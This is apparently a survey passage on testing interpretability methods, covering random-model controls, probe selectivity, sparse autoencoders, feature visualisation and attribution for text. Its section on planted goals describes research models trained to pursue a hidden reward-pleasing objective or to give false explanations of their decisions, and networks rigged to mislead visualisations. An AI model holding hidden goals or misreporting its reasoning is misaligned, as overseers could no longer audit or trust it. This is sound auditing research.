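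They designed tasks in which a correct map should highlight only some of what is in the picture. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a certain group of classes. In the examples they show, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object, while the random networks' maps highlighted both. Guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients.

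These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network learned. They do less to answer the finding about later layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks rather than randomising one layer at a time, and a map can depend on the early layers and still ignore the last ones. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, from a few examples. They are right, though, on the broader point that a random control is informative only if the trained and random models ought to give different results, and that even then, passing it is a minimal requirement. Both methods passed on the new tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

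### Random labels for probes

A probe can have the same problem, because it is also a trained model. A powerful enough probe may learn a concept from its labelled examples instead of reading it from the language model's activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn this way.

Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be class 17 and "ran" always class 3. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

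Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. A linear probe and a small neural network both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly. On the control task, the linear probe reached only about 71%, while the neural network reached about 93%. The linear probe's selectivity was about 26 points and the neural network's was less than 5, so the neural network could have got most of its part-of-speech result by memorising words.

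This control removes the pattern in the labels and leaves the language model intact. It tests the probe, and a selective probe can still find information that the model never uses. The control also helps explain why researchers usually prefer linear probes to more accurate but more flexible ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE has no labels to shuffle, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with noise of the same mean and variance. In others they kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

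They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 random features per SAE. The language model was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. In many settings, the SAE also reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

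This last control suggests that good scores can come from the input words alone. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time the word "Paris" occurs, and some trace of that vector survives the random layers. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "Paris", and a language model can describe that feature correctly, even though the transformer has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens does separate the trained models from the random ones. A feature that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features respond to meaning instead of single words, but it stayed low in the random models. Features in the noise control also had high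 entropy, so high entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, and the measure is useful only together with a good description score.

Some comparisons do favor the trained model. Bricken and colleagues had found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In a study of chess, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a fork, don't correspond to rare tokens the way many concepts in language do.

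### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. If a good score requires learned features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse. They trained SAEs with three kinds of restriction:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that the features write stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
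- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each feature fires stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They report that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is again a language model's accuracy at predicting from a description when a feature fires. Sparse probing uses the single feature that best separates two classes. For causal editing, the researchers move feature activations from one city to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both goals.

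The headline figures for probing and editing come from different restricted SAEs. The fuller results for one design, BatchTopK, in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
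| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder frozen, uniformly random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Decoder frozen, random but matched to real activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen, uniformly random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.73 for causal editing belongs to the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how random that decoder is. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. At that limit the direction has the form

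0.8 × r + 0.6 × u

where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training chooses u freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A feature that starts at right angles to a concept can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about thirty times as high as chance.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any of the 73,728 features could come within cosine 0.8 of an arbitrary concept. This is correct, but a feature may not need to be that close to be useful, and a sum of features can be closer to the concept than any one of them. Suppose four features start at right angles to each other and to a concept, and each is turned towards the concept as far as allowed. Each then has a component of 0.6 along the concept and 0.8 along its original random direction. If the four fire equally,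 the concept components add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, while the random components, which are at right angles to each other, add up to only 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sum therefore has a cosine of about 0.83 with the concept.

The table fits this explanation. Causal editing scores fall as the limit on the decoder tightens, reaching about 0.56 when the decoder cannot move at all. That score overstates what the frozen decoder achieves, because an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact and so scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, the test barely separated a working SAE from a useless one. One frozen SAE reproduced none of the variance and probed at chance, yet scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. The difference was clearer in the middle layer of Gemma, where the fully trained SAE scored about 0.23 above an edit that changes nothing and the SAEs with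 frozen decoders scored about 0.07 above it.

Freezing the decoder is also a weak control for interpretability and probing, because both scores depend on when a feature fires, and the encoder, which determines this, is still trained. Freezing the encoder tests these scores more directly and produces a wider gap. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. That 30% is still surprisingly high for random firing patterns. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

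Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is poor evidence that there is no difference. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs overall. Still, an SAE can get respectable scores with very little learning in one of its halves, so a score means little without a random baseline for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

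### Recovering features from artificial data

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct settings of 3,200 features and 20 active features.

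When all the true features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered from this data, so the other designs reconstructed the activations in a different way.

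In a more realistic version, some features occurred in 6% of examples and others in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Some of these failures are unsurprising, because any method has little to learn from when a feature occurs three times in a million examples. The failure with equally common features is more concerning, because rarity doesn't explain it.

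TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, where its restricted versions came about as close to the fully trained one as those of the other designs. TopK features can also turn off when a text is rephrased without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features stay active after such rephrasing. In GPT-2, common features were stable, but the rate for rare ones fell from 0.65 to 0.50 when the number of active features rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many rare features only just make it into the top K, so a small change in wording can let another feature displace them.

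The artificial data are limited because their true features fire independently, while real concepts such as "beach" and "sea" tend to occur together. The artificial activations are also sums of separate directions, as real activations would be under the superposition hypothesis. The experiment therefore shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features even when the hypothesis is true.

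### Planted cues in image classifiers

Passing a random control shows only that a method responds to something the model learned. To check whether the method gives the right answer, researchers can test it on a case where they planted the answer.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues added a misleading cue, such as a visible mark or a slightly blurred background, to one class of images and confirmed that classifiers trained on the data relied on it. They then tested whether saliency maps, concept activation methods and methods that rank training examples by influence could help a user find the cue without knowing in advance what to look for.

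None of the three kinds of method reliably exposed an unknown cue, and they did especially badly with blur, which has no location for a heat map to highlight. Saliency maps also suggested that classifiers relied on cues they did not use. These false alarms are perhaps more damaging than the misses, because a user who sees a hospital tag highlighted on an X-ray cannot tell whether the classifier has learned a shortcut or the map would highlight any sharp-edged object.

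The concept methods had a different difficulty, because a user has to suspect blur before she can collect blurred images and test for it.

### Planted goals and rules in language models

The 2025 exercise in which searching the training data proved a good alternative to SAEs had a known answer. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it predicted the automatic raters used in training would score highly, including things that nobody wanted. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not find it.

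The exercise is good evidence that SAEs can contribute to an audit, but much weaker evidence of how much they contribute, because the successful teams had several tools and investigated only one model.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured the contribution of each tool separately. The study trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields of information. Each model followed its own hidden rule, a decision tree using one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give confident explanations based on the wrong fields, and some learned no explanations.

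A language model acting as an investigator received ten of another model's decisions and one tool's output for each. It wrote a rule, which a second language model used to predict the other 90 decisions. The table gives the average accuracy of these predictions in percent, with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
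|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The logit lens treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and reads off the most likely tokens. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing made no reliable difference. When the models' own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. When they weren't, only gradients and RelP helped, by about 3 to 5 points. Both gave one score per input field, so they were in effect saliency maps.

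The gain was larger for identifying which fields a rule used. In the no-explanation models, the investigator's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, was 78% with RelP and 62% without any tool. When the investigator had only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was accounted for by whether a field belonged to the hidden rule. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for the gradients, and less than 3% for the logit lens and the SAEs. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

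Saliency succeeded in these tests, but the task suited it. The hidden rule depended on a few of ten labelled fields, and saliency methods are designed to pick out the inputs that matter. The gain also looks smaller when compared with the results of a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. The program assumed only that the rule was a decision tree, searched for trees that fitted the ten decisions, and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5%, about the same as the investigator with gradients.

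The test may also have put the newer tools at a disadvantage. The SAEs and transcoders came from Gemma Scope and were trained on the original Gemma models, so they might have had no features for a rule that a model learned later. The gradients came from the retrained model itself. But an auditor would often have to examine a newly altered model with SAEs or transcoders trained on the old one.

The way the researchers planted the rules can also affect the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the Pando models had lost some of their ordinary abilities. On a standard test of conversation, the sampled models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the models on the same rules by a gentler method, which restored much of what was lost. The logit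 lens tended to become more useful on the models whose abilities improved most, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor result.

### The argument from saliency's record

Critics of circuit and feature analysis often appeal to the history of saliency maps. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Saliency maps convinced people because they looked right.
2. Saliency maps failed when researchers tested them properly.
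3. Features and circuits convince people because they look right.
4. Features and circuits will therefore fail as well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to making this argument in print, but they list more disappointments and give a reason to expect others.

It is largely true that people were convinced by how saliency maps looked. Guided backpropagation became popular because it produced sharp images, but the comparison with edge detectors showed that a sharp image proves little about the model.

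Saliency methods have had both successes and failures, depending on the question and the test. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test on ordinary photographs, and Hooker and colleagues found integrated gradients no better than a random ranking of pixels. Several kinds of saliency map also missed planted cues. But plain gradients passed the weight test, and in the Pando experiments, saliency scores were the only kind of internal evidence that helped.

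Some feature and circuit results are supported only by how plausible they look. A list of SAE features with convincing labels is one example, and Heap and colleagues have shown that a transformer with random weights can yield such a list. An untested attribution graph is another. The circuit for Mary and John and the handmade curve detectors have better support, because researchers predicted the effects of interventions or rebuilt the mechanism, and either attempt could have failed. The comparison with saliency maps is fair for much published work, but not for these two cases.

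The last step is the weakest. Several disappointments in a row are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the next method will disappoint unless the failures share a cause. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest one: large models are too complex for people to grasp. If they are right, nobody will ever fully reverse engineer such a model. Researchers could still answer narrower questions, such as which of ten fields a decision depended on, and RelP often identified the right ones.

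Critics can still make the more modest argument that circuits are a poor use of limited research money, which is harder to answer. In the Pando experiments, SAEs and circuit tracing added nothing reliable, even though the model was small and the rules used at most four fields. This agrees with the earlier results of Smith and colleagues, though Marks and Peng and colleagues would reply that such tests miss what SAEs are good for. To settle this, someone would have to plant goals in many models, using goals that no input field reveals, and then give some investigators SAEs and others the same amount of time with simpler tools.

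## How text differs from images as input and output

In the Pando experiments, gradients helped an investigator work out which parts of a text a model relied on. But a gradient's meaning is less obvious for text than for a photograph, because a word can only be replaced by another word and can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

### A gradient that points to no word

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the table of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Researchers can therefore compute the gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of "good" as easily as with respect to a pixel. The gradient gives the direction of change in the embedding that raises the logit fastest. But a small step in that direction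 almost certainly produces a vector that is not the embedding of any token.

To get a statement about text, one can use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a word with embedding e by a word with embedding e′:

change in m ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

This is the formula for attribution patching with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of activations. It can be inaccurate when two words have embeddings that are far apart. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and the output were m = 4e − e². If "good" has the embedding 1, m is 3 and the gradient is 2. If "superb", with the embedding 4, replaces "good", the formula predicts that m will rise by 6, but it falls by 3, to 0.

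In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how well gradients predict the effect of replacing a token in Gemma 2 2B. Using prompts for 50 sparse autoencoder features, they searched for single-token replacements that raised a feature's activation. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, those near the top raised the activation barely more often than those near the bottom, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total increase. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens did raise it more often. The gradient can therefore roughly narrow the search, but it is a poor predictor of what any particular token will do.

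A pixel has one gradient per colour channel, but a token has one for every coordinate of its embedding, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 of those. To colour the token, a heat map has to reduce these gradients to a single number. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by its coordinate and adds up the products. Another method, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes as a baseline, adds up the absolute values of the gradients. For an embedding of (1, 2) with the gradient (3, −1.5), the first method gives 3 − 3 = 0 and the second gives 4.5, so one map leaves the word blank and the other colours it strongly. Neither map shows how the output would change if the word were replaced with a different one.

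### Paths that leave the vocabulary

For an image, integrated gradients follows a straight line from a black baseline to the photograph, and the points in between are darker versions of the photograph. For text, the line might run from the embedding of a padding token to the embedding of "good", and the points in between don't correspond to any word.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from points on the straight path used by integrated gradients to the nearest real word, and designed a path that stays closer to the vocabulary. At each step, their method picks a real word near the current one, then adjusts its coordinates where needed so that each keeps moving in one direction from baseline to word, as the calculation requires. The points on the new path are therefore near words but usually not words.

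On a collection of film review sentences, the new path cut the average distance to real words from 0.34 to 0.23 in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The researchers tested the scores by removing the 20% of words that each method ranked highest. The probability of the predicted class fell by 0.31 with the new path and by 0.25 with the straight one. The new path did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, RoBERTa on longer film reviews, it also stayed closer to real words, but the probability fell less than with the straight path (0.20 against 0.23). Staying close to real words seems to help but doesn't guarantee better scores. A review with a fifth of its words missing is also unfamiliar text, so the test has the same weakness that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain their image classifiers.

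The circuit method EAP-IG also runs the model on vectors that don't correspond to any word, because it blends the token vectors of two prompts. It still did best in the original MIB comparison, so the objection is a reason to test such scores rather than discard them.

Some models have a more natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask's embedding comes to represent "no information at this position". Models that only predict the next token have no trained equivalent. Because the training replaces whole tokens, only the two ends of the path from mask to word occur in training, though the paper describes the whole path as familiar to the model.

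### Swapping real words

The most direct way to test how a word affects the output is to replace it and run the model again. This is easier with text than with images. Changing "John" to "Mary" is quick and leaves an ordinary sentence, which is why prompts that differ only slightly make good baselines. Turning a husky into a wolf without altering the rest of the photograph takes far more work, and covering the husky with a grey square is quick but makes the image unnatural.

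Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, drew heat maps for single neurons by trying 32 replacement tokens at each position in a prompt and recording the neuron's activation. The colour of a token shows the largest drop in activation that any replacement caused, and the height of its bar shows the smallest. If a neuron's activation is 10 and the replacements leave it between 1 and 9, the largest drop is 9 and the smallest is 1. In this example, the position matters a great deal but another token does almost as well as the original, and a single gradient score could not separate these two facts.

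This map takes 32 runs per token, or 384 for a 12-token prompt. Some properties also can't be changed by editing one word. Sarcasm or a formal style can be spread over a whole passage, and rewriting the passage changes many other things too.

### Constructing an input that excites a unit

Saliency methods start from a given input. In feature visualisation, researchers start from a unit and construct an input for it:

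x* = the input x that makes f(x) largest

where f(x) is the unit's activation. For an image network, the procedure usually begins with random noise, computes the gradient of f for every pixel, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. This works because every intermediate step is a valid image, so small improvements add up. Without restrictions the result looks like noise, so researchers add penalties and other constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Such pictures have been a main source of evidence about what the units in InceptionV1 respond to.

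*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) applied the same procedure to the word embeddings of a small model trained on image captions. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word. When the researchers replaced each vector with that word, the resulting phrases activated the neurons less than phrases found by searching the captions.

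A second approach worked better. Each position held a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the model received the corresponding mixture of embeddings. The researchers added random noise and gradually sharpened the probabilities until nearly all the probability at each position was on one word. The resulting five-word phrases activated neurons more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", searching the captions turned up only horse racing, while the constructed phrase also included motorcycles.

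Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, adapted feature visualisation to a much larger model, but Thompson and colleagues describe the result as unsuccessful. They themselves gave up on moving smoothly between words and searched among real tokens. Their objective is

L = f(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t)

where t is the prompt and a token's surprise is high if a language model finds it unlikely after the preceding text. A larger λ gives more readable prompts and lower activations. The algorithm keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ. At every step it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens per position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, runs the model on all of them and keeps the best variant for each λ. A run of 300 steps takes about 200 seconds.

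One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". A search for prompts that maximize its activation also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "for EX'd example", which a researcher would be unlikely to find in a dataset. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs with different starting prompts, so a single unsuccessful run is poor evidence about a neuron. The neuron also responded, at activations up to about 5, to many unrelated texts that a search for only the maximum misses.

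Thompson and colleagues compared their discrete search with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, using random directions in the residual stream as targets. The search reached higher values along these directions when it could produce gibberish, but the scan did slightly better when the prompts had to be about as predictable as normal text. Discrete search is therefore most useful for finding unusual inputs, or for studying a few features without scanning a large dataset.

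The *ADAPT* method starts from text to which the model assigns high probability, then swaps tokens, taking replacements from a gradient-based shortlist or from the model's own predictions. It beat Thompson's algorithm on 78.6% of 486 features. Surprisingly, readable prompts were not easier to interpret. When three raters judged how clearly prompts showed a feature's pattern, adding a penalty for unlikely text to an older search method made no significant difference to the ratings, but prompts with higher activations were rated better.

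### Pictures that mislead

Even on images, where the optimisation works well, researchers disagree about how much the pictures explain. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for units in InceptionV1 and asked which of two photographs would activate each unit more. With synthetic reference images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs that strongly activated the unit, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

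The synthetic pictures clearly carried information, but the photographs that the researchers included as a simple baseline carried more. The comparison somewhat favours photographs because participants had to judge photographs, but it is the fair test if the aim is to understand how a network handles them. Both figures are probably inflated, since one of the two options excited the unit very strongly and the other very weakly.

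Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that produce misleading visualisations. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations in progress with 99.49% accuracy. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit on photographs and the donut unit on visualisations, so visualising it produces images of donuts. Disguising every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

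A second trick, which needs no classifier, adds units with thresholds that photographs never reach but visualisations do, because visualisations activate units much more strongly. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, the researchers used it to make all 512 visualisations look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would tamper with a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class, such as "cat", with those produced by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. Although the synthetic cat eventually excites the cat unit, through most of the network its activations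 are no more like those of a cat photograph than a photograph of another class would produce. The test covered only units in the last layer, so it is weaker evidence about units in early layers, such as the curve detectors, which researchers also tested with artificial curves.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other activations. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. If she guesses the midpoint for every other input, her error is at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two inputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution scores, this result does not establish how often real units are this hard to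 predict. The group recommends using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Naming a unit

A picture or a list of strongly activating texts still needs a name. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names the units of image networks automatically. It uses pictures in which people have labelled regions as "lamp", "sky" and so on. For each unit, it marks the areas where the activation is high and compares them with each concept's labelled regions:

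score = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active on 50 squares of a grid and lamps cover 40, with 30 squares in both areas, the score is 30 / 60 = 0.5. The unit gets the name of its best-scoring concept if the score is high enough.

Text has no comparable set of regions labelled for thousands of concepts. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI instead gave GPT-4 passages marked with a GPT-2 neuron's activation at each token and had it write a short description of the neuron. A language model then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on further passages. They scored the description by the correlation between the guessed and real activations. In later versions, such as the one Heap and colleagues applied to random transformers, the model only judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

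Network Dissection can only assign names from its list, so a unit for an unlisted concept gets a poor name or none. A language model isn't limited to a list and can write descriptions such as "phrases that introduce an example, even misspelled". However, the description's score then depends on how the language model interprets it, whereas the labelled image regions in Network Dissection don't depend on the network being studied. With either method, the name also depends on which images or texts the researchers used.

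### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how serious this dependence can be. They ran more than 620,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events, often beginning with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects from pockets and bags.

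Two annotators labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is hardly any evidence that the neuron has a special role.

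Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and look alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and the furthest neighbourhood in the Quora region is unrelated to the one in the region for novels. Some patterns extend beyond a single neighbourhood. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27.0% of the word-neuron combinations they tested. This happened in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets for 7.4% of combinations.

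Searching a more varied collection offers some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each set of top prompts came from at least two of them. It also studied only neurons that promote a particular next token, which are likely to behave more consistently. Requiring two datasets is a weak check, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to have clearer meanings than BERT's neurons, but the "living rooms" feature that ignored French sentences had a misleading name for the same reason.

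### Choosing a target in a long answer

An image classifier produces all of its class scores at once, and a researcher picks one to explain. A language model writes a token, adds it to the input and then predicts the next one. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 predictions, and a saliency method produces a separate heat map for each.

One target for explanation is the probability of the whole response. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences from the text a model was given and measures how likely the model still is to produce the original response word for word. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a score. In one example, 32 removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

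Heat maps of a prompt are harder to interpret when the early words of an answer help to predict the later ones. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 7". The model can copy the final "7" from its own sum. A heat map of the prompt for that final token may therefore be almost blank, even though the answer depends on the 3 and the 4.

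Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that most existing methods add up the direct effects of the prompt on each generated token and ignore the effects of generated tokens on each other. Their method, CAGE, includes both. The nodes of its graphs are tokens or sentences, not internal features as in circuit tracing. CAGE applies any ordinary attribution method at each step of the answer, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then traces every path in the graph back to the prompt.

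In the example, suppose the first "7" depends equally on the 3 and the 4, with shares of 0.5 each. The final "7" depends on the first "7" with a share of 0.9 and directly on the 3 with a share of 0.1. The total influence of the 3 is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

and that of the 4 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Counting only direct effects on the final token would have given 0.1 and 0. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%.

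The rescaling hides how large the raw scores were. Scores of 0.01 and 0.01 become shares of 0.5 and 0.5, just as scores of 10 and 10 would, so a token that barely depended on anything looks as if it had strong causes. A word that counted against the answer gets no score. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores made the totals unstable, and they present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not as a description of the network's internal computation.

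*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the idea to models that read both images and text, and its method can explain a single token, a phrase or the complete response. FlashTrace, another extension, follows attribution from a span of the answer through the reasoning to the source text, according to *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026). Other researchers score whole sentences, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of the reasoning, typically those in which the model plans or backtracks.

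### What the model would have written instead

Methods that keep the original answer fixed explain why its words were likely, but they cannot show that a different prompt or opening would have led to a different answer, because the model never generates one. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports an effect that these methods could not have measured. On school mathematics problems, reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was substantially longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start with each of the four words and let it continue, so the opening word itself affected the length.

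Another advantage of text is that researchers can edit a language model's intermediate output as easily as its prompt, whereas an image classifier has no readable intermediate output. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used this to study prompts that contained a hint about the answer. A hint can change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. To isolate the second effect, researchers give the model the prompt without the hint, together with reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. This reasoning shifted the model's predictions even when it never mentioned the hint, both by making the hinted option more likely and by making the others less likely.

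An attribution score for a reasoning step therefore needs to be interpreted cautiously. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens are best understood as the state a model carries from one step to the next, and that this state need not match what the words mean to a person. In the hint experiment, a heat map could correctly mark a reasoning sentence as important even though a person reading that sentence would find no trace of the hint that produced it.

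## How transformers differ from convolutional networks

Some difficulties in applying saliency methods to language models come from text, such as gradients that don't point toward any actual word. Others come from the transformer architecture and would also arise in a transformer that processes images.

### Connections that change with the input

A convolutional filter's weights stay fixed after training, cover only nearby positions and are the same everywhere in the image. Olah's team could therefore read the connections between curve detectors directly from the weights, because the same five-by-five grid of weights describes a connection for every photograph. The input still affects which units pass on a signal, since a unit with a negative total outputs zero, but it cannot change which positions a unit reads from.

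A transformer's weights are also fixed after training and shared across positions, but how much each position reads from the others depends on the input. An attention head computes a query for the token that is reading, and a key and a value for every token it can read from. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then sums the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

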